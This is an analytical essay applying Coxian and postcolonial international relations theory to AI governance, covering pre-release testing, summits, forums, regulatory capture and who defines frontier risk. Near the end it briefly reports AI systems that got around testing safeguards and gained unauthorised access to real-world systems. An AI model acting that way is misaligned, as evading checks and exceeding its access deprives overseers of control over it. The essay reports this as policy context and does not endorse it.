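# Critical, Postcolonial and Global South Perspectives on International AI Governance

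## What critical and postcolonial scholars ask about AI governance

International AI governance is the set of principles, declarations, treaties, technical standards and institutions that governments and companies use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Governments have added to it quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A growing part of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few firms build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Much of the writing on AI governance is about how to make these arrangements work better. Scholars in the critical and postcolonial traditions of international relations (IR), the study of politics between states, start by asking who wrote the rules, whose fears set the agenda and who gains from the result.

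Governments raise these questions too. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) covers the September 2026 General Assembly speeches, in which governments outside the Western AI powers and China asked for wider access to AI and a larger role in shaping its rules. Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

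Most of the countries making such demands belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Some authors prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses that term for countries in those regions and the Caribbean that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have been racialised as minorities. Scholars contest both labels, which put India in the same group as Tuvalu and leave China's place uncertain.

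### Problem-solving theory and critical theory

The Canadian scholar Robert W. Cox (1926–2018) worked at the International Labour Organization in Geneva before teaching at Columbia University and York University in Toronto. His 1981 article *Social Forces, States and World Orders*, published in the journal *Millennium*, became a founding text of critical theory in IR. A Brazilian journal printed it in Portuguese as *Forças sociais, Estados e ordens mundiais* in 2021, and the Doha Institute published another translation in 2026.

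Cox wrote that theory is always for someone and for some purpose. Brincat (2016), in *Traditional, Problem-Solving and Critical Theory*, reports that this is reputed to be the most-quoted line in IR theory and sees it as echoing the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, who held in the 1930s that every theory of society contains political motivations. Cox meant that theorists see the world from a particular position, such as that of a rising or declining power or a dominant or subordinate class, and that this position affects what they notice as a problem. He did not mean that all theory is propaganda, since good theorists reflect on their position and partly get beyond it. He thought theory presented as having no standpoint deserved the most suspicion.

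In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) reviewed a 600-page book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas and found the word "we" in it more than 400 times. He objected that explaining why "we" need global rules does not explain why the states and companies that hold power would create them.

Cox then distinguished two kinds of theory by their purpose. Problem-solving theorists accept existing institutions and power relations and try to make them run smoothly by dealing with particular sources of trouble. Because they treat this framework as fixed, they can narrow a problem to a few variables and study those closely. Critical theorists ask how the framework came about, whom it serves and whether it is changing. Their wider view is less precise because both what they study and the concepts they use keep changing. Cox held that critical theorists may prefer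 a different order, but only one that people could feasibly reach from the present one.

Readers disagree about whether Cox ranked critical theory above problem-solving theory. The IR scholar Chris Brown thinks he did, and adds that the critical theories of the 1980s never fulfilled their promise while problem-solving work contributed much more. E-International Relations' *IR Theory* rejects the claim about ranking, because Cox openly credited problem-solving theory with its analytical strengths. The 1981 text only partly supports that defence. Cox did credit those strengths, but he wrote that they rest on a false premise, since no social order stays fixed, and he called the assumption of fixity an ideological bias. He also acknowledged that problem-solving theorists can reply that his criticism does not make their methods any less useful, and can doubt that anyone obtains scientific knowledge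 of historical processes. The same doubt applies to AI, where it is much easier to check whether a safety test catches a dangerous model than to check whose interests the testing regime serves.

### An example: testing models before release

The US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. The following month President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order gives no purpose for those 30 days except to decide which models it covers. They also find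 it unclear whether the new access will connect to the centre's testing.

A problem-solving analyst would take the companies, the agencies and the voluntary basis as given and look for faults in the design. The analyst might ask whether 30 days is long enough, or whether test results predict how a model behaves once millions of people use it. An official could act on the answers within months. Experts at a July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise discussed such questions, and several wanted continuous assessment because models change after release.

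A critical scholar would ask how access to the models came to depend on one government and a handful of firms under its jurisdiction. In October 2026, the Trump administration reversed its decision to ask developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times (2026) covered in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*. Britain is a close ally, hosted the first AI safety summit and runs one of the best-known testing institutes. If its early access can depend on a request from Washington, a country with no institute and no alliance has very little bargaining power.

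The critical scholar would then look for feasible alternatives. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. The proposal therefore lacks the two governments with the most direct hold over the firms. Pakistan's question also applies here, since an oversight body could widen control over frontier AI or merely pass it to a slightly larger group. The November 2026 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A problem-solving reader would take that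 as a reason to coordinate, while a critical reader would ask who decides when the parties disagree.

Answering the critical questions would not show whether the tests work. People in countries with no say over testing also have a strong interest in that narrower question, because they will use the models anyway.

### What postcolonial scholars add

Cox built his account from production, social classes and forms of state, while postcolonial IR scholars begin with empire. They argue that European states were ruling much of the rest of the world while the modern system of sovereign states formed, taking land, labour and raw materials and writing the international law that justified it. The familiar textbook account instead describes a system of equal sovereign states that grew up in Europe and gradually took in the rest of the world. Independence gave former colonies legal standing in an order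 that others had designed, but left much of the distribution of wealth and industry unchanged. On this view, describing a country's weak position in AI as a late start hides the history behind it.

Their other theme is knowledge. Colonial administrators treated European ideas as universal and everyone else's as local custom, and postcolonial scholars look for the same ranking in present-day expertise. In AI governance, they ask whose idea of risk gets into the rules. Okolo and Raji contrast the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, with the African Union's 2024 strategy, which groups risks by the kind of harm to African societies. One of the strategy's categories is risks to African values, which includes the loss of indigenous knowledge. Another is environmental harm, which Okolo and Raji connect to the continent's experience of pollution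 from mining and oil.

Exclusion also creates practical disadvantages. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, while those who did not write them pay to adapt. Early advantages then compound, so the first standard can win without being the best. Any latecomer, even a rich one, could suffer in the same way, so a sceptic can accept that the outcome is unequal and still reject the colonial explanation. To answer the sceptic, postcolonial scholars have to show, case by case, that colonial history determined who came early and who came late.

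### The forums and their members

Governments discuss AI in dozens of places, and the rules on who can take part differ widely. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) contrasts the G7, the OECD and the AI summits with the United Nations, where all countries meet on formally equal terms but struggle to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, had covered many of the same issues in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

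| Forum | Who belongs | What it does on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Guests in 2026: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea | Leaders' declarations; the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting framework for AI developers | Tanner and colleagues |
| OECD | Mostly high-income countries, with Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico among them. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay follow its AI principles from outside | AI Principles of 2019 | Okolo and Raji |
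| AI summits | Whoever the host invites. Hosts so far: the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India | Non-binding declarations | Center on International Cooperation |
| AI safety institutes | By 2024 Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had set up institutes or AI offices | Testing and research, partly through a joint network | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI |
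| United Nations | All 193 member states in the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance; 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Resolutions, annual debate, scientific reports | Tanner and colleagues |

Kenya also joined the network of safety institutes at its founding in November 2024, as its only African member. The institutes' emphasis has since shifted. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States had both renamed theirs by 2025, and that that year's Paris summit replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

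China and the United States, the two AI powers, are building their own groups of countries. Twenty-nine countries signed China's agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise observed that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the summer it had 24 signatories, including Argentina, Chile, El Salvador and Panama.

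Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend this crowded landscape. They compare it to the internet, where many routes protect traffic against the failure of any one, and they consider a single central body premature for a technology that changes so fast. They also observe that the centres of AI governance sit roughly where the cables, laboratories and investment are, and they use this concentration as a template for institutions. This is strong problem-solving analysis, but a critical scholar would ask why the concentration exists, because a network built around existing hubs gives most influence to those who already have it. Kerry and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want wider access to standards bodies for low- and middle-income countries.

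### The 118 countries

The best-known statistic in this debate is that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries were party to all of them. It comes from the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General formed in October 2023. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

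The sample consisted of the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024). A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant document, but not merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Of the 193 UN member states, 21 were party to one initiative, 23 to two and 24 to between three and six.

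The 118 states include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African Group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

The figure of 118 is more reliable than the figure of seven. The seven countries at the top are the members of the G7, and because the sample includes a G7 statement, hardly any other country could have scored seven. Removing that statement would not change the 118, because all seven members endorsed other documents on the list.

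The Advisory Body's count excluded the UN's own instruments, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and regional initiatives such as the African Union's strategy. It counted states rather than people, and the 118 do not include China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, all populous G20 members. It also measured endorsement, which is a poor guide to influence. A government that signed a finished text at Bletchley received the same score as the government that hosted the meeting. The Council of Europe entry has the opposite problem, since Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the drafting, yet Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed the convention by July 2025.

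The choice of sample also suited the Advisory Body's conclusion that the UN should host new AI institutions. Chesterman, the Advisory Body's principal researcher, now calls the seven initiatives the "most important", a stronger claim than the original "prominent", and rounds the 118 down to a hundred.

The Advisory Body expected its survey to be out of date within months. Since then, India has hosted a summit, the Chinese and American groups have recruited members in the Global South, and a summit in Rwanda in April 2025 produced an Africa Declaration on AI that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. In July 2026, all 193 UN member states had a place at the first Global Dialogue. A recount using the 2024 method would omit the Dialogue and the Africa Declaration because it excludes UN and regional bodies. Attendance was only part of the complaint. Okolo and Raji want Global Majority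 countries to help originate agreements rather than be invited to sign what others have drafted. In September 2026, Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* carried a Reuters report that developing countries were still pressing for a greater role in setting the rules.

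## Hegemony and the governance of frontier AI risk

Hegemony usually means the dominance of one state over others, but critical IR scholars use the word in a narrower sense. They take it from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), an Italian communist leader who developed the idea in notebooks he kept in Mussolini's prisons. Gramsci wanted to explain why workers in western Europe had not followed the Russian revolution of 1917. He concluded that the ruling classes there governed mainly by consent, and relied on the police and the army when consent failed. Schools, churches, newspapers and political parties spread a view of the world in which the existing order seemed natural, and employers and governments made real concessions to keep people attached to it.

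Robert Cox extended this idea from national to world politics in a 1981 article and again in *Gramsci, Hegemony and International Relations* (1983). Some critics of AI governance now make the same kind of argument about frontier-risk governance, meaning the rules, tests, summits and institutes that deal with severe harm from the most capable models. They suspect that it lets a few companies and states lead the world while appearing to protect it.

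### Cox's model of world order

Cox treated every world order as a combination of three kinds of force. Material capabilities include technology, organisation, wealth and weapons. Ideas include both assumptions that nearly everyone shares, such as that states deal with one another through diplomats, and the competing views of justice held by different groups. Institutions help stabilise an order. They at first reflect the power relations of their time but can later develop independently of them. Cox did not think that any one of these forces always determines the other two.

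Cox used "hegemony" to mean a fit between power, ideas and institutions, so one state having the greatest material strength was not enough. He classed the interwar years as non-hegemonic, although the United States already had the largest economy, because no widely accepted ideas and institutions matched American power until after 1945.

A group that pursues only its own economic interests can dominate others but cannot lead them. To lead, it has to win allies, make concessions and present its programme as good for everyone. Gramsci called the resulting alliance of social forces, institutions and ideas a historic bloc. In his account, the leading group may concede a good deal, but never its control of the economic activity on which its position depends.

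Cox argued that world hegemony begins inside one country. Once a class has established its leadership at home, its companies, culture and technology spread abroad as models. The countries they reach often go through what Gramsci called a passive revolution, in which elites bring in parts of the new model without a popular movement behind them. Gramsci's main example was the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century.

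A hegemonic group can often absorb its opponents. Cox compared hegemony to a pillow, which absorbs blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to rest on. Italians used the word *trasformismo* for drawing opposition leaders into the governing coalition, and Cox extended it to ideas. "Self-reliance", for example, began as a demand that poor countries develop independently of the world economy. By the early 1980s, he wrote, international agencies were using the term for do-it-yourself welfare programmes.

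In the 1983 article Cox listed five ways in which international organisations sustain hegemony:

- They embody rules that help the hegemonic order to expand.
- They are themselves products of that order.
- They make its norms look legitimate.
- They co-opt elites from peripheral countries.
- They absorb ideas that might threaten it.

Cox argued that the leading state usually proposes international organisations, or at least supports them. It consults second-rank powers early and then seeks the agreement of some peripheral countries. Weaker members agree partly because the rules leave them room to adjust. Cox, who had spent 25 years as an official of the International Labour Organization, expected little from people who join such bodies hoping to change them from within.

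### The argument about AI

Applied to frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A few firms and states in the global North control the technology.
2. These firms and states have defined the main problem with AI as severe risk from frontier models.
3. They have built the institutions that deal with the problem, as they define it.
4. Other governments consent to these institutions and come to see the problem in the same way.
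5. The result protects the position of the firms and states that lead.

From these premises critics conclude that frontier-risk governance is hegemonic in Cox's sense. The first three would show only that the leaders in a technology also lead in regulating it, which is common and may be harmless. Consent distinguishes hegemony from plain domination, and the last premise distinguishes it from a public service. Some critics take that premise to mean that the leaders intend to protect themselves. Cox's model requires only that the arrangement protects them, so evidence that officials and engineers sincerely fear a catastrophe does not refute this version of the premise.

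### Writers with and without Gramsci

Xiong Jie draws explicitly on Cox to argue for alliances of state and society. The emphasis on society follows from the strategy of Cox, who thought a new world order would have to start with new historic blocs inside countries, which could then change international institutions. On that view, a government gains little from a seat at a summit if it has no such bloc behind it.

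Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make a similar claim about agenda-setting power. They observe that in the autumn of 2023 policymakers described frontier AI as a turning point for humanity that might lead to great public benefit or irreparable harm, but then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and light-touch safety institutes. Because of this mismatch, they ask who defines the agenda of frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it and who stands to gain or lose. They think these questions are more fundamental than the ones about pre-deployment testing that received much of the attention at the British summit. However, the mismatch is weak evidence of hegemony, because modest results are also likely when many governments with different interests have to agree on a text quickly.

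The economist Cecilia Rikap comes closer to Cox's subject. In *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), published by the British think tank Common Wealth, she describes a ruling coalition between the largest American technology companies and the federal government. She bases the idea partly on the work of Giovanni Arrighi, a historian of capitalism who himself adapted Gramsci's concept of hegemony to world politics. From Arrighi she takes the point that partners can increase their joint power over third parties by cooperating, even while they compete with each other. She also draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how a state can exploit a global network when companies under its jurisdiction control a bottleneck.

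Rikap cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, formed in 2018, as an example of the coalition's influence on policy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They recommended large public investment in AI and stronger intellectual property rights, arguing that China might overtake the United States. Rikap also sees industry influence in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which she says mainly regulated harmful uses of the technology and did not make companies disclose their training data. Her reading leaves out the order's requirement that developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety-test results to the government, which was inconvenient for the companies.

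### Who controls the technology

Critics have good evidence that control is concentrated but are imprecise about where it lies. Common Wealth's report describes American companies as collectively holding a bottleneck in frontier models. Rikap names two partial exceptions: the French company Mistral, which depends on American capital, and China's DeepSeek, which releases its models openly but also offers them through Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

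China does not fit the phrase "global North". It negotiates at the United Nations alongside the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, and is also one of the two states whose companies build frontier models. Rikap argues that relations between the Chinese government and its technology companies differ little from those in the United States. A more accurate premise would therefore refer to firms in two rival countries. This makes Cox harder to apply, because a hegemonic order has one leading bloc, and two competing blocs look more like a struggle over who will lead.

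### Who defined the problem

The British government chose frontier AI as the subject of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By then Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and the gap between rich and poor countries, but the summit's focus was frontier AI. Some critics object to the idea of a single "humanity" that needs protection from AI.

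The framing has lasted into the Paris Declaration of November 2026, whose signatories put particular weight on misuse in cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over autonomous systems.

The focus on frontier risk has been challenged, and the countries that led it have not always defended it. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain, which had done most to put frontier risk on the agenda in 2023, declined to sign.

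### What companies tell governments

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, offer the most systematic evidence on how companies try to influence AI rules. Regulatory capture occurs when the companies that a public body oversees bend its decisions towards their own interests. The term implies that the regulator would otherwise serve the public, whereas Cox, in his account of hegemony, would treat the state as part of the historic bloc from the start. Birhane and colleagues recommend measures including declarations of conflicts of interest and more transparency in rule-making, which would be minor fixes if Cox is right.

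The researchers first drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, based on earlier studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries and ten months of weekly expert meetings. The list includes lobbying, bribery, hyping technologies and sponsoring research. They then coded 100 news articles. The first 25 came from a pool the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods: the months around the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, those around the 2024 Seoul summit, and those around the 2025 Paris summit.

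Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped in part on 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they could not agree on, which left 249 instances of capture mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three around the Paris summit.

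The method strongly affected some results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' pool but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The experts had collected articles because they seemed relevant to capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage. But those figures reflect only one news agency's reporting, and the searches covered policy only in the United States, the EU and Britain. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any mechanism caused any regulatory outcome.

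About half the articles also contained a narrative that justified industry influence. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15, and then appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. All of these are arguments for fewer rules. Fear of catastrophe does not appear among the recurring narratives, even though the researchers sampled the months around two summits with frontier risk on the agenda. The study therefore supports the view that companies try to shape what governments regard as common sense, but gives little support to the claim that they do so by promoting frontier risk.

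### Who built the institutions

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American, and the others came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. Governments that were home to none of the companies had no guaranteed say in the choice, even if their citizens would use the models.

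Ministers at the same summit issued their own statement on shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* lists the signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on this list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand.

The network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco with nine countries and the European Union as members. The United States was chair, Kenya was the only African member, and no member came from Latin America. A Coxian reader would see Kenya's place as co-optation, since a single member from a continent lends legitimacy without changing the majority. Kenya's presence does seem to have had some effect on the work, as members tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, in a 2025 exercise. After the US government lost interest in the word "safety", the network dropped it from its name and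 became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that suits a technical body better than a political one.

Companies have also gained a formal place beside governments. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a working lunch at the 2026 G7 summit in France, where the leaders met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the declaration that Government.nl published that November. The declaration calls for new standards, and the companies those standards are supposed to bind helped to agree its text, which makes this the closest thing in the recent record to a historic bloc.

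The September 2026 call for mandatory testing is evidence against this view, because Finland and Norway launched it and neither has a leading frontier company. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, also asks for shared reporting of serious incidents and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Critics can reply that the signatories accepted the AI leaders' definition of the problem, but smaller states proposed these rules without the United States or China.

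### Who consented

The six texts and bodies in the table attracted quite different groups of signatories or members.

| Text or body | Signatories or members | United States | China | African and Latin American participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Chile, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda |
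| Safety institute network, November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Kenya |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 58 countries | No | Yes | The African Union Commission, among others |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, first version, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Kenya, South Africa |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No | Sierra Leone |

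Bletchley was the only summit where the United States and China both signed the declaration. Even there, a smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing models before release. It included the United States, Britain, several of their allies and the leading companies, but not China or any African or Latin American government. This closely matches Cox's description of how a leading state treats its partners, in which second-rank powers take part in the substance and others endorse the general principles.

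On 22 September, Stanciuc listed Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not joined the Finnish and Norwegian call. By 25 September, the number of supporting countries had risen from 20 to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative. France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration in November.

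Some of this consent came with conditions. The leaders who signed the September call wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Someone applying Cox could describe these passages as concessions a hegemonic group makes to hold its allies. Kenya and South Africa may equally have obtained something they wanted. The wording alone cannot settle the matter, but evidence of whether the promised expertise arrives would help.

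A leader's signature is also weak evidence of what a population thinks. In *Common‐sense Constructivism and Hegemony in World Politics*, the political scientist Ted Hopf credits Cox with combining material power and ideas, but argues that Cox reduced Gramsci's "common sense" to elite views on political economy. Gramsci meant the everyday assumptions of ordinary people. Hopf argues that in large emerging powers, ordinary people's assumptions may frustrate their leaders' plans for the country's place in the world. To show hegemony over AI in the full Gramscian sense, scholars would need to study newspapers, classrooms and opinion surveys in the signatory countries as well as attendance lists.

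### Whom the result protects

Critics suggest two ways in which frontier-risk governance could protect the leading companies. Strict testing might keep competitors out by costing more than smaller firms can afford. Voluntary commitments might give governments a reason not to pass stricter laws. The same rule could not easily do both, because it would have to cost enough to exclude competitors yet little enough for the leading companies to prefer it to stricter laws.

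The Seoul commitments fit the second account better. Companies chose their own thresholds, and no government could enforce the commitments. The Paris Declaration is harder to classify. Government signatories agreed that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and gave companies' need for legal certainty as one reason. The developers acknowledged the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of models, but also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The signatories included Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, all of which release or host open models, which suggests that these companies did not see the declaration as an attempt to shut out open competitors.

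No one has yet shown that frontier-risk governance has increased the leading companies' market share or profits. The companies were already ahead before the Bletchley summit, and capital, chips and talent are more obvious explanations for their lead since then.

### Objections to the argument

The United States now opposes much of what the argument describes as an American project. It refused to sign in Paris in 2025, voted against the UN's Scientific Panel and asked American developers to stop giving Britain early access to their models. President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, including a 100 per cent tariff if the European Union agreed on a common digital tax. One reply, found in Common Wealth's report, is that the United States has changed its method but not its aim. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration wants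 the rest of the world to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards, and Rikap reads this as an attempt to rebuild American hegemony. This may well be right about American aims, but it concerns exports rather than frontier-risk governance. It also fits poorly with Cox's definition of hegemony, because a government that relies on tariff threats is using force where a hegemonic power would rely on consent. A strict Coxian might conclude that the United States led on AI safety for little more than a year and has since returned to domination.

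The alliance between the American state and its technology companies is also full of conflict. The government has taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel and claims 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China, and in 2026 it temporarily banned foreign use of some Anthropic models. Rikap calls the partners "frenemies" and regards such disputes as bargaining within the coalition. She thinks the government is the weaker side. Microsoft's active contracts with the US Department of Defense were worth a little over $1.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against annual revenue of $281.7 billion, while the department relies on the company's cloud for a growing share of its work. Such conflict is compatible with Gramsci's idea of a historic bloc, which he never pictured as harmonious. But if scholars count both cooperation and conflict as signs of the same alliance, they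 need another way to tell when it has ended. Rikap offers one, since she expects the alliance to break if either side becomes strong enough to stop making concessions.

China's signature at Bletchley is also hard to explain as an effect of hegemony, because China was the United States' main rival and had no obvious motive for accepting American or British leadership. It had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier. Cox's followers could call the signature absorption of an opponent, but China set up a competing organisation in 2026, which an absorbed opponent would not usually do. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese government shared some of the concern about severe risks and saw little disadvantage in signing a non-binding text.

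One objection is that a danger can be real even if the company warning of it stands to gain. The September call referred to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. These incidents are no less serious because American companies disclosed them or European leaders put them on the agenda. Cox's framework does not help estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and its users would be wrong to treat the source of a claim as evidence that it is false. They can accept that the risk is severe and still ask why a few companies set the thresholds, or why one kind of severe harm receives more money and attention than another.

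The most general criticism is that the theory can fit any outcome. Kenya's joining a network can be explained as the co-optation of its elites, and its staying out as exclusion by the network. Both American support for safety rules and American opposition to them count as forms of leadership. Birhane and colleagues' list has a similar weakness. It includes both exaggerating what a technology can do and playing down its risks, so companies that make opposite statements can appear in the same table. An essay published on the website E-International Relations adds that Cox neglected conflicts within social classes and never established that the alternative to a liberal world economy would be peaceful or desirable.

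### What would count against it

The argument becomes testable if its defenders say in advance which concessions a hegemonic order could not survive. They could start with Gramsci, who held that a leading group never gives up control of the economic activity on which its position depends. In frontier AI, that activity is the training and release of models. Suppose the institution that Finland and Norway proposed existed, Kenya and South Africa had an effective vote in it, and American and Chinese companies delayed a profitable model because it had ruled against them. If the American and Chinese governments accepted this without being forced to, it would be very hard to maintain that frontier-risk governance protects the leaders. So far the signatories have only asked UN members to explore such an institution.

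Researchers could also check whether countries that depend heavily on American cloud services, chips or aid sign frontier-risk texts more readily than similar countries that do not. If they found no difference, dependence would be a poor explanation of consent. They could track the testing institutes' budgets to see whether the priorities of Kenya, or of any later member from the Global South, change the institutes' spending. They could compare what testing costs a leading company with what it costs a new one, to see whether the rules keep competitors out.

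## Whose risks come first

Two governments can agree that a frontier model might one day help someone build a biological weapon and still disagree about which harms to address first. One may want its officials to work on testing such models. The other may worry more about facial recognition at protests, a welfare algorithm that turns away eligible people, or a call centre that is about to close. Any ranking of harms depends on how likely and severe each one is, but also on whose losses count and who assesses them. Critical scholars argue mostly about those last two points.

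### "Humanity" as the thing to be protected

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to a 2020 proposal by the international relations scholar Nathan Sears. Sears wanted governments to make the survival of humanity a goal of security policy, much as they already do with the survival of the state. He built on securitisation theory, which explains how leaders turn an issue into a security matter. They claim that something valued, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence, and use that threat to justify measures that people would not normally accept.

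Sears replaced the state with humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected. Unlike a state, humanity has no government that can claim to speak for it, so whoever sets out to protect it first has to decide what it is and what it needs. Hobson and Corry recall that Europeans once excluded some peoples from humanity, grouping them with nature as "savages". They add that the image of a single endangered humanity hides how unequally people are exposed to extreme risks and contribute to them.

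Sears also replaced threats with risks. A threat is close and direct, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. Since there is no end to such conditions, exceptional measures could become permanent. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

Their remaining worry is where security language comes from. Much of it took shape in the United States in the 1940s and during the Cold War, when it divided the world into friends and enemies. Officials who apply it to the whole planet may keep dividing the world this way, and the most powerful states would decide what counts as an emergency.

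Hobson and Corry conclude by asking whether emergency measures might produce collective action against dangers that no state can handle alone, or might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They do not deny the dangers, and Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They mention AI only in passing, noting that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak had met AI industry leaders to discuss existential risk.

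The point about who speaks for humanity applies well to AI. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, companies decide what level of severe risk is intolerable for everyone. The fear of permanent emergency powers has less support, because the summits on frontier risk have mostly produced voluntary promises. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping was also about what might happen later.

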